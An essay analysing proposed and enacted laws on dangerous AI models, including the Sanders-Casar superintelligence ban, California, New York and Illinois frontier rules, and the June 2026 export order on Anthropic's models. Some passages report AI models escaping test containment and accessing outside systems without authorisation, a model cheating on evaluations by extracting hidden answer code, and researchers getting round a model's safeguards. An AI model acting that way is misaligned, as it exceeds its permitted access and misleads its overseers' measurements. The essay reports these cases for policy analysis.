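Separately, the bill would pause work on advanced AI until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had safety rules and a review process. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A company with 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that number in about 29 days, while a laptop performing 10 trillion a second would need more than 30,000 years.

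| Part of the bill | What makes it apply | When a developer can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | More than 10^25 operations in training | Before training starts |
| Precursor ban | One listed characteristic | Usually after testing, and perhaps long after release |
| Superintelligence ban | Better than people in most domains, or able to destroy or disempower humanity | Possibly only once the system exists |

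The rule that one characteristic is enough makes sense if each is dangerous by itself. A model that helped people make nerve agents would be dangerous even if it were bad at AI research. But the rule also makes it more likely that a harmless model will appear illegal. Suppose evaluators test a harmless model for all six characteristics, and each test independently has a 5% chance of wrongly finding the characteristic it tests for. There is a 26% chance that at least one test will make this mistake.

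### Recklessness and punishment

Schlangen reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In *Staples*, prosecutors had to prove that the owner knew his rifle could fire automatically. Under a recklessness rule, prosecutors could convict someone who was aware of a serious risk that his model had a prohibited characteristic and kept it without a good enough reason.

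A recklessness requirement protects some innocent holders. A student who downloads a popular model for her homework without knowing that it can hack into computers is not reckless. A company is in a much worse position if early tests show its model breaking into several practice networks and it cancels the remaining tests to avoid finding out more. A recklessness requirement gives developers less reason to avoid testing than a knowledge requirement would, because the company might benefit from having stopped if prosecutors had to prove knowledge.

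The difficult cases would involve people who work in AI and follow the news. Prosecutors could argue that such a person must have known that a leading model might be able to accelerate AI research, especially after two members of Congress announced that models already could. His defence would depend on whether the risk was large enough and whether he had a good reason to take it. Jurors would have little experience with either question.

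The maximum sentence of 20 years is twice that for possessing a biological agent in a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies, and four times that for Britain's image-generator offence. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, this means the government could dissolve a company, cancel its charter and permanently bar it from doing business.

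Sentences could be lower than the 20-year maximum, and a judge would presumably give a careless hobbyist far less than a chief executive who ignored repeated warnings. But a prosecutor who can threaten 20 years has a lot of power in plea negotiations, as William Stuntz pointed out about other broad offences. The threat may work better against an individual engineer than against a large company that can afford years of litigation.

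### Whether the bill would outlaw existing models

Schlangen's main complaint is that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies are developing now. His best evidence is the sponsors' claim, in their press release, that AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursors.

A court would need better evidence than a press release to establish what a particular model can do. It would also have to interpret the first characteristic. A model that writes the code for an experiment that a human researcher designed has automated part of the research, but a defendant could reasonably argue that "the process" means all or most of the work, including choosing the experiment and interpreting the results.

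That argument would not help with the alternative wording, "greatly accelerate". Schlangen cites an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace by more than 50%. Whether that counts as "greatly" is debatable, as Schlangen accepts, and progress on well-specified tasks may be faster than progress in research generally.

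The phrase "could lead to" may be less broad than it seems if courts treat the six characteristics as a complete list, because prosecutors would still have to prove one of them. If courts treat them as examples, prosecutors could argue that almost any advance in AI, including better memory, might lead to superintelligence. A legislature could remove the doubt by stating that the list is complete and letting the new department propose additions.

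Sanders and Casar might accept that their bill covers some existing models. They want to pause advanced development, and the department could supervise the removal of dangerous abilities only if some systems already had them. But Casar has stressed that he is not calling for a halt to all AI development, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. If the models that millions of people use for ordinary work have a listed characteristic, the precursor clause would restrict much more than the next generation of systems.

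A company can retrain or withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Those people would need a clear announcement that the model was illegal and some time to delete it, since many would have had no reason to think they were doing anything wrong.

### The case for the ban

The sponsors think these problems are small compared with the danger. Sanders compared AI development to racing towards a cliff, where a sensible driver brakes instead of just easing off the accelerator. Casar called superintelligence an "AI superweapon" in WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026). He worried about a system that was smarter than people, ignored commands to shut down and could develop weapons of mass destruction.

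Some people who build AI support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thought the most likely outcome of the present course was an existential catastrophe. We can't infer what most of their colleagues think from the opinions of two men who chose to support the bill, but their support makes it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of politicians who do not understand the technology.

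Sanders's office also points to several incidents in the summer of 2026. In late July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. It later acknowledged that the models had also accessed four other public services. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got out of test environments run by other companies and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access.

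These incidents happened during testing, so rules on releasing AI to the public would not have prevented them. This supports the sponsors' decision to restrict systems before release, but it gives less support to a ban on possession, since the immediate problem in each case was poor containment. Andrew Ashworth accepts offences of failing to safeguard a dangerous object. Such an offence could punish a company for testing a hacking model on a badly isolated network without punishing everyone who had the model. The sponsors could reply that a company will eventually build a system that no safeguards can contain, and that by then it will be too late to punish anyone.

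Supporters of these bills often compare AI with nuclear weapons. They describe the 20-year maximum sentence as "similar to existing penalties" for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Casar argues that if the heads of AI companies sign statements warning that AI could become as dangerous as nuclear weapons, the country needs a federal agency for AI like the one it had for those weapons.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fits the size of the possible harm. If a single AI system could destroy humanity, it would be absurd to wait until someone used it. But the comparison is less helpful for deciding who has broken the law. Nobody builds a nuclear bomb by accident, and a private person has no ordinary use for one. But a developer may train a model to write software and discover months later that it is also very good at breaking into computers, when thousands of people may already be using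 it for harmless work.

Casar cited a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, in which about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban on superintelligence and about 25% opposed one. The poll suggests that the general idea is popular, but not that the same people would want to imprison someone for possessing a less powerful model that had one of the six characteristics.

### China

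President Trump opposes the bill's approach. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him as telling the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He and other Republicans argue that restrictions would help China overtake the United States.

Casar replies that nobody can win such a race, because the winner falls off the cliff first. He also argues that Chinese companies train their models on American ones, so a US pause would slow them too. This is plausible while they remain behind and dependent on American models, but a long pause would give them a strong reason to develop their own methods. The bill would therefore make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls. Sanders points out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev reached a nuclear arms agreement in the 1980s despite their political differences,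 according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly*.

Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill to separate American and Chinese AI development would instead restrict technology by country of origin. Such a rule could cover a weak Chinese chatbot, but it would not cover an American model that could design biological weapons.

### Safety research under the bill

Researchers sometimes need the systems that the bill would ban. To find out whether a model resists being shut down, an evaluator has to test a model that might do so. Developers may also train a small model to behave badly so they can study how to detect and correct the behaviour.

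The sponsors' summary and press release do not mention an exemption for this work, though short summaries can leave out exceptions. According to both documents, the department would monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal. Government supervision would protect researchers the department knew about and approved, much as Britain's planned scheme would protect authorised testers of image models. But a university group working independently would need a defence in the statute itself.

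Some evaluators test a model without possessing it. They send it questions over the internet, while the developer keeps the parameters and can cut off their access at any time. A possession ban without an exemption would be a greater threat to researchers who study the calculations inside a model, because they usually need the parameters. That would be unfortunate, since their work might show how to remove a dangerous ability without destroying the model.

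### Guidance before the outcome

An engineer has nothing like a speedometer to show whether another month of training will produce a system capable of disempowering humanity. A lawyer could therefore object that a ban on such systems does not guide the engineer's conduct, because she might learn that she had broken the law only after doing so.

Many laws, such as those against killing people, forbid outcomes. People can follow these laws because they know from long experience which actions are likely to kill. Nobody has comparable experience of creating superintelligence. The strict response is to stay so far from creating it that misjudging the distance does not matter. The precursor clause and the pause both try to make people do that.

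The computing limit gives much clearer guidance than the list of characteristics, because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. But the number of operations is only a proxy for what the model will be able to do. Suppose better methods halve the number of operations needed for a given level of ability every year. A model that needs 8 × 10^25 operations today would need only 10^25 in three years, so it would no longer be above the limit, even though it would be just as dangerous.

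This helps explain why the 2025 draft treaty would restrict some research as well as AI development. A limit on computing power is much easier to maintain if nobody is looking for ways around it. The treaty's drafters thought their proposal would have been technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it at the time, but warned that new development methods could make it less effective. They also acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

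Restricting research would create problems that a ban on possessing models largely avoids. A researcher who discovers a more efficient training method may need only a few pages to explain it, and the same method might make a medical model cheaper to train. She would still know the method even if she deleted every prohibited model she had. If the law forbade her to publish it, American courts would have to consider whether the law violated the First Amendment.

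The treaty's drafters were responding to the argument in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Someone who accepts that argument will probably think that preventing extinction justifies losing some useful research. The restrictions are much harder to defend if the risk is remote or if researchers could reduce it by continuing to work on these systems.

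### The British bill

Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the UK Parliament. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, drafted the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* lists three aims: to prohibit the development of superintelligence in the UK, to "monitor and restrict" its precursors, and to have Britain lead negotiations on an international agreement.

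Monitoring a precursor is milder than banning its possession. A regulator could require a company to report that its model had begun to speed up AI research. The regulator would then examine the evidence and decide whether to restrict the model, so the company would learn its obligations before it risked punishment. Under the American precursor clause, a developer that made the same discovery would already possess a banned system.

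The disadvantage of monitoring is delay. A regulator that took six months to review each report might act too late to restrict an AI system that could improve itself very quickly. The regulator would probably need the power to order an immediate pause while it investigated. A criminal penalty for ignoring that order would be easier to justify than one for possession, because the developer would have received a specific instruction.

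Sobel's bill has little chance of becoming law because it is a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely pass because Parliament gives them little time. Sobel's bill does not appear to have passed by December 2026.

### Narrower American proposals

The Sanders and Casar bill has not passed either. Sanders's Senate version (S. 5493) and Casar's House version (H.R. 10538) were both still in committee after the November 2026 elections and do not appear to have moved by December. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them after the new Congress begins in January 2027.

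Democrats won control of both chambers in those elections, which should make a hearing easier to get. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona responded by calling for a pause, federal regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence. But Trump remains president, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override a veto.

Casar now seems interested in a smaller first step. In an interview released on 11 November, he suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might attract some Republican votes. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to his existing bill. But Schlangen found that this bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it. The first precursor characteristic is much broader than recursive self-improvement, since a model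 that only helps human researchers work much faster could have it.

A bill limited to recursive self-improvement would need its own definition. It might not need a possession offence, because self-improvement is something a developer lets a system do. Congress could, for example, prohibit companies from letting an AI system train its own successor unless a named person had approved the design and could stop the training. Engineers would know how to comply, and people who used the same model to write ordinary software would not be breaking the law. The main difficulty would be deciding how much human involvement was enough, because a manager could approve every design without properly reviewing it.

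Representative Ro Khanna of California announced another approach in late September. According to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, he wanted at least a temporary ban on AI that can improve itself and change its objectives without human input. A new agency would have independent auditors inside every leading AI company. He planned criminal penalties for developers who "disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems" or who "knowingly deploy" an unauthorised system.

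Khanna's penalties would probably satisfy Ashworth better than the precursor clause, because they punish people for doing something that makes an accident more likely. They would not cover someone who stole a dangerous model and had not yet used it. Sanders and Casar's bill would let the police arrest the thief immediately, but Congress could also allow that without criminalizing everyone else who had a copy, by making it an offence to possess a stolen model or to possess a model with intent to cause harm.

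## Capability rules for large AI developers

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, and none of these laws makes it a crime to possess one. They require developers to publish safety plans or report serious incidents, and the authorities enforce them with civil penalties or fines instead of prison. Officials can still have a lot of power over AI developers without a possession offence. In June 2026, a letter from the US government led one company to withdraw two models from all their users within hours.

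### What the enacted laws require

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers any "frontier developer", meaning someone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold is ten times the one above which Sanders and Casar's bill would pause AI development.

*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, sets two levels of duty. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model when releasing it, such as its intended uses. It must also report any critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the state within 15 days. A "large" frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

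The plan must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control.

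The law therefore covers companies based on how much computing power they use, and each large company writes its own capability test. Because the state can penalise a company for breaking its own plan, companies have a reason to promise little. Suppose one company pledges never to release a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and another pledges only to consider the risk. If both release such a model, the first has broken its plan and the second may not have.

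New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same thresholds and similar duties. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The filing requirement resembles the American registration rule for pathogens, but a scientist who fails to register can go to prison for five years, while an AI company that fails to file would face only civil penalties.

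Illinois's version, Senate Bill 315, became law in early July 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement absent from the California and New York laws, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audits and safety plans become compulsory only in January 2028, a year after the whistleblower rules.

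The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating capability itself. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses a systemic risk, but the developer can argue that its model does not. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as posing a systemic risk because of what it can do.

| Law | Who has the fullest duties | Notable requirement | Maximum penalty |
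|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety plan and follow it | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | File a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
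| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Test the model, reduce its risks and protect it from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue in the previous year. The European fine could be far larger, since 3% of a $20 billion turnover is $600 million. The main penalty clauses in California and New York mention only large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to publish or report appears to face no penalty under them.

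The state laws pose little risk to researchers. Few university groups have enough computing power to count as frontier developers, and New York also exempts academic research at its accredited colleges. In California and New York, a developer can let outsiders evaluate a new model without first publishing a report, because this does not count as deploying it. Under a version of the Illinois bill, giving access for research does not count as deployment either. The EU's AI Act excludes models developed and used only for scientific research.

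The state laws also don't regulate people who only download an open-weight model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers in New York. A developer that publishes its model's weights (parameters) has the same duties as one that keeps them private. California expects large developers to plan how they will secure unreleased weights, but does not forbid them to release those weights. The EU exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk.

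### Compute and revenue as stand-ins for capability

As with Sanders and Casar's proposed pause, a developer can tell before training, without waiting for test results, whether a limit on computing power applies to it. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell early that a definition covers them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. New York's wrist-flick test for gravity knives would have met these criteria poorly.

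As with proxy crimes, the stand-in, here the computing power used in training, can fail to match the real danger. Distillation, training a new model on a stronger model's answers, can reproduce some of the stronger model's abilities with far fewer operations. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model also takes relatively little computing power, so someone who does this to a dangerous model does not become a frontier developer by doing so.

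Revenue is an even weaker guide to danger. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies but acknowledged that those companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), New York's act originally covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators later replaced this spending threshold with California's revenue threshold.

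That change matters for a startup that raises $2 billion and spends $500 million of it training a model before it has sold anything. The first version would have counted it as a large developer, but the final law does not, even if its model is the most capable in the world. A company whose revenue jumps from $400 million to $5 billion in a year also avoids the heavier duties until the following January.

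The thresholds also cover some harmless developers. A big retailer might use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model so inefficiently that models trained with less compute outperform it. The retailer would still have to publish a plan for catastrophic risks and, in Illinois, pay for an audit. This mistake is tolerable when it only creates unnecessary paperwork, but it would be much harder to defend if crossing the threshold were a crime.

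### California's vetoed bill

California had nearly adopted a stricter law, Senate Bill 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down and barred them from releasing it if doing so created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or a comparable disaster. Early versions also made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, dropped this requirement before the final vote.

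Developers of open models objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers, and that they might be liable for what others did with modified versions. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the bill would discourage companies from sharing models and so harm university researchers, who often cannot afford to train their own. Amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. This resolved the first objection but not entirely the second, because a developer would still have had to judge what others might do with its model.

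When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The two decisions can be reconciled, because a badly placed threshold does less damage when it leads only to disclosure than when it can block a release.

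SB 53 omits the "kill switch" and outside audits that earlier proposals would have required, as the law firm Steptoe points out. It also lets a developer release a model regardless of test results, as long as the developer follows its own plan and reports honestly. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that late amendments cut the $10 million maximum penalty and reduced the duties of companies with revenue below $500 million.

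A California State Assembly committee listed two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents of even this milder bill, and the AI company Anthropic among its supporters. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

### The June 2026 halt

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cybersecurity. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

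The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone, including the American citizens whom the order did not cover.

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

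#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal framework was at least plausible, but noted that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

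Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the letter's legal basis is uncertain. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but it covered all foreign nationals who were not lawful US residents. It also relied on the principle that releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. A Fable user receives answers but never sees the model's weights. In 2016 the Commerce Department itself said potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

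Commerce could reply that foreign companies can use distillation to extract a model's abilities from its answers, a practice Anthropic has itself complained about. But the rules on exports to foreigners inside the country do not cover the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that members doubted existing law covered it.

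#### The reasons

The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg obtained it and published it on 16 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The public learned the reasons mostly from the two sides' competing accounts.

Both accounts start with a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got Fable to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It adds that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic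 tested could write the same code.

Those were Anthropic's own tests, but an outside expert also thought the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, had read the Amazon report and told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The best argument for the government is that Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. Only the safeguards kept Mythos's hacking abilities from the general public, so officials had reason to worry about any way around them, even if the first demonstration was trivial.

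#### Discretion without a prosecution

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". According to S&P Global (2026), he said other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to. He named Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that assesses models. Anthropic reports that the centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is unclear what evaluation justified the order.

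A prosecutor who charges someone with possession has to name the offence and, if the defendant contests it, prove the facts to a jury. Commerce restricted a product without publishing any evidence, and it chose a single company. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and the Defense Department was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic. New York's police had to choose among thousands of people with folding knives, but this case shows that enforcement can be selective even when there are only a few companies.

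The order was milder than a prosecution in other ways, since nobody faced prison for having built the models and it ended after 18 days. But anyone who wilfully broke it could have been prosecuted. Wilful violations of American export rules carry up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in Sanders and Casar's superintelligence bill. The order was also harder to challenge than most agency decisions, because the export control statute exempts the Commerce Department from the usual law on judicial review, but one company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June.

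The threat of another order may matter more than the order itself. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part. Prosecutors similarly obtain guilty pleas by holding a heavier charge in reserve.

Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models. It also added a filter that blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless requests from programmers.

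### Two federal drafts

Anthropic had said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute. In autumn 2026 it circulated a draft bill to lawmakers that would create one. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes how it would work:

1. Independent evaluators from a Commerce Department register would examine developers' models.
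2. An evaluator who found an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.
3. Commerce could ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other department or official could suspend it.

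Under this procedure, Commerce would have had to show a judge in June that Fable was about to cause a disaster. The evidence Anthropic describes would have fallen far short of that standard. Sacks's account is more alarming, but a working cyber weapon does not necessarily threaten $1 billion in damage, and a judge would have wanted proof. The company that wrote the draft would have benefited from this protection, but so would any other developer that received such a letter.

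Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) had published a discussion draft of their own in June. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026), the draft would have required developers to publish safety plans and undergo independent audits, much like the Illinois law. The two later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which The News International reports would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

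Both drafts would also limit state regulation of AI. For three years, Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have blocked state laws that regulate AI models, while leaving laws on the use of AI in place. Anthropic's would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Rules of these kinds make up most of what California, New York and Illinois require.

### Objections from both sides

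*Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, from the left-wing news site Truthout, argues that Anthropic's draft is too weak. It criticises the draft's narrow conditions and points out that developers could pay their own evaluators. The draft forbids payments that depend on the result, but an evaluator who hopes to be hired again may still hesitate to report a threat.

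The word "imminent" may exclude the worst risks. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of enabling an attack next month that would kill 60 people, and another has a 1% chance of enabling one within ten years that would kill 100,000. The first model would cause 54 deaths on average and the second 1,000, but a judge would probably find only the first threat imminent. California's definition requires the harm to come from a single incident, so it excludes a model that helps 1,000 criminals kill one person each.

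Other critics think governments are too quick to restrict models based on their capabilities. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the June order a bad idea, badly applied. It argued that export controls work only on physical goods that officials can track, and that officials cannot track software in the same way. Anthropic warned that if one narrow way around a safeguard were enough reason to recall a model, no company could release a new one, because every safeguard in use has such weaknesses. When a Republican congressman asked about the agency's policies, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

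The two sides disagree partly about whether it is worse to act too late or to suspend a harmless model. An official who can act within 90 minutes may stop a disaster that a court would be too slow to prevent, but may also take a harmless product away from millions of people. Congress could reduce both risks by letting the Commerce Department suspend a model for a few days and requiring it to justify any longer suspension to a judge. The department would then have to produce its evidence while a mistake could still be corrected with little harm.

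Even a well-designed suspension power would not cover copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. To cover those copies, Congress would have to regulate the people who hold a model as well as the company that made it.

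## Which criticisms carry over to AI developers and researchers

A law that covered everyone with a copy of a dangerous model would face the same four criticisms as possession offences: that it punishes a status, catches innocent holders, gives officials too much discretion and obstructs lawful work. How well each applies depends largely on whether the holder trained the model, downloaded it or is testing someone else's.

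### Training a model and keeping a copy

The criticism about punishing status is strongest when someone can become guilty without doing anything. For example, Lawrence Robinson could have broken California's law against being addicted to narcotics without ever touching a drug in the state.

The objection that possession involves no act is much weaker for a frontier developer. Even with 10,000 chips, a company might need more than nine months to reach the computing threshold in California's AI law, and its staff would have to choose the data, pay for the electricity and keep the chips working. The company may still be blameless if it could not have predicted what the model would be able to do, but that is a separate objection about fault.

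Downloading a model is an act too, but it may have been lawful and harmless at the time. The holder can come under a ban later because an evaluator discovers an unknown ability, or because a programmer publishes software that lets the model do more. Strands Agents, which makes free software for running AI models, claims to have raised Claude Opus 5's score in this way from 30.16% to 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. This is the vendor's own figure, and Opus 5 can't be downloaded. But better software could do the same for an open-weight model without changing anyone's files, whereas John Copeland's knife became illegal only after it had loosened.

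The Model Penal Code's act requirement does not solve this problem, because someone who downloaded a model received it knowingly and has known about it ever since. He just had no reason to delete it. Once he has a reason, the complaint that the offence punishes a status is much weaker, because he can delete a file in seconds, while an addict cannot simply decide to stop being addicted.

A rule can also punish status if it depends on what kind of person the holder is, as Markus Dubber complained about New York's gun laws. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models did this to foreign nationals, including any who had helped build them. The government could answer that it was trying to keep the technology from foreign states, but nationality is a crude guide to who would pass it on.

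### How measured capability depends on the tester

Possession offences are especially unfair to people who cannot tell what they have. Even expert testers can get very different results from the same AI model.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two widely reported scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same day in September 2026. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that presents the games to the model and controls what it can remember between moves. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning and compressing long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives results for different amounts of reasoning.

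| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Suppose a legislature banned every model that scored above 60% on ARC-AGI-3, although the test does not measure anything dangerous. Astra would be illegal according to seven of these twelve results but not the other five. A tester could not assume that more reasoning would bring out more ability, since Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little when it used the Standard harness.

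ARC Prize reports both a Standard harness score, which compares models under the same conditions, and a Provider Adapter score, which shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. A law about danger should probably give more weight to the second, because an attacker would use the best tools he could get. But that makes it harder for a holder to know whether his model is legal, since someone may release better tools next month that raise its score.

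Officials could also misread such scores. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of similar changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When Astra came out, many reports nevertheless compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's coverage made this mistake.

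The evaluator METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. But Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) got three very different estimates depending on how it treated the attempts in which Sol cheated.

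| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This is a sensible way to do research but a poor basis for a conviction. METR also thought the wording of the instructions could affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication because METR had signed a confidentiality agreement.

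It isn't obvious how a law should treat a model that cheats. A model that steals the answer to a task hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it has shown some skill at getting round restrictions. Sanders and Casar's bill lists a version of that skill as a precursor to superintelligence.

New York's wrist-flick test had a similar weakness, because the result depended on who flicked the knife and how many times. But everyone present could see whether the blade had opened, whereas METR had to decide what counted as a success. The flick test also directly measured the property that the law prohibited, while an AI test usually provides only indirect evidence of a dangerous capability. For example, a model could answer every exam question about nerve agents and still be little help to a novice in a laboratory.

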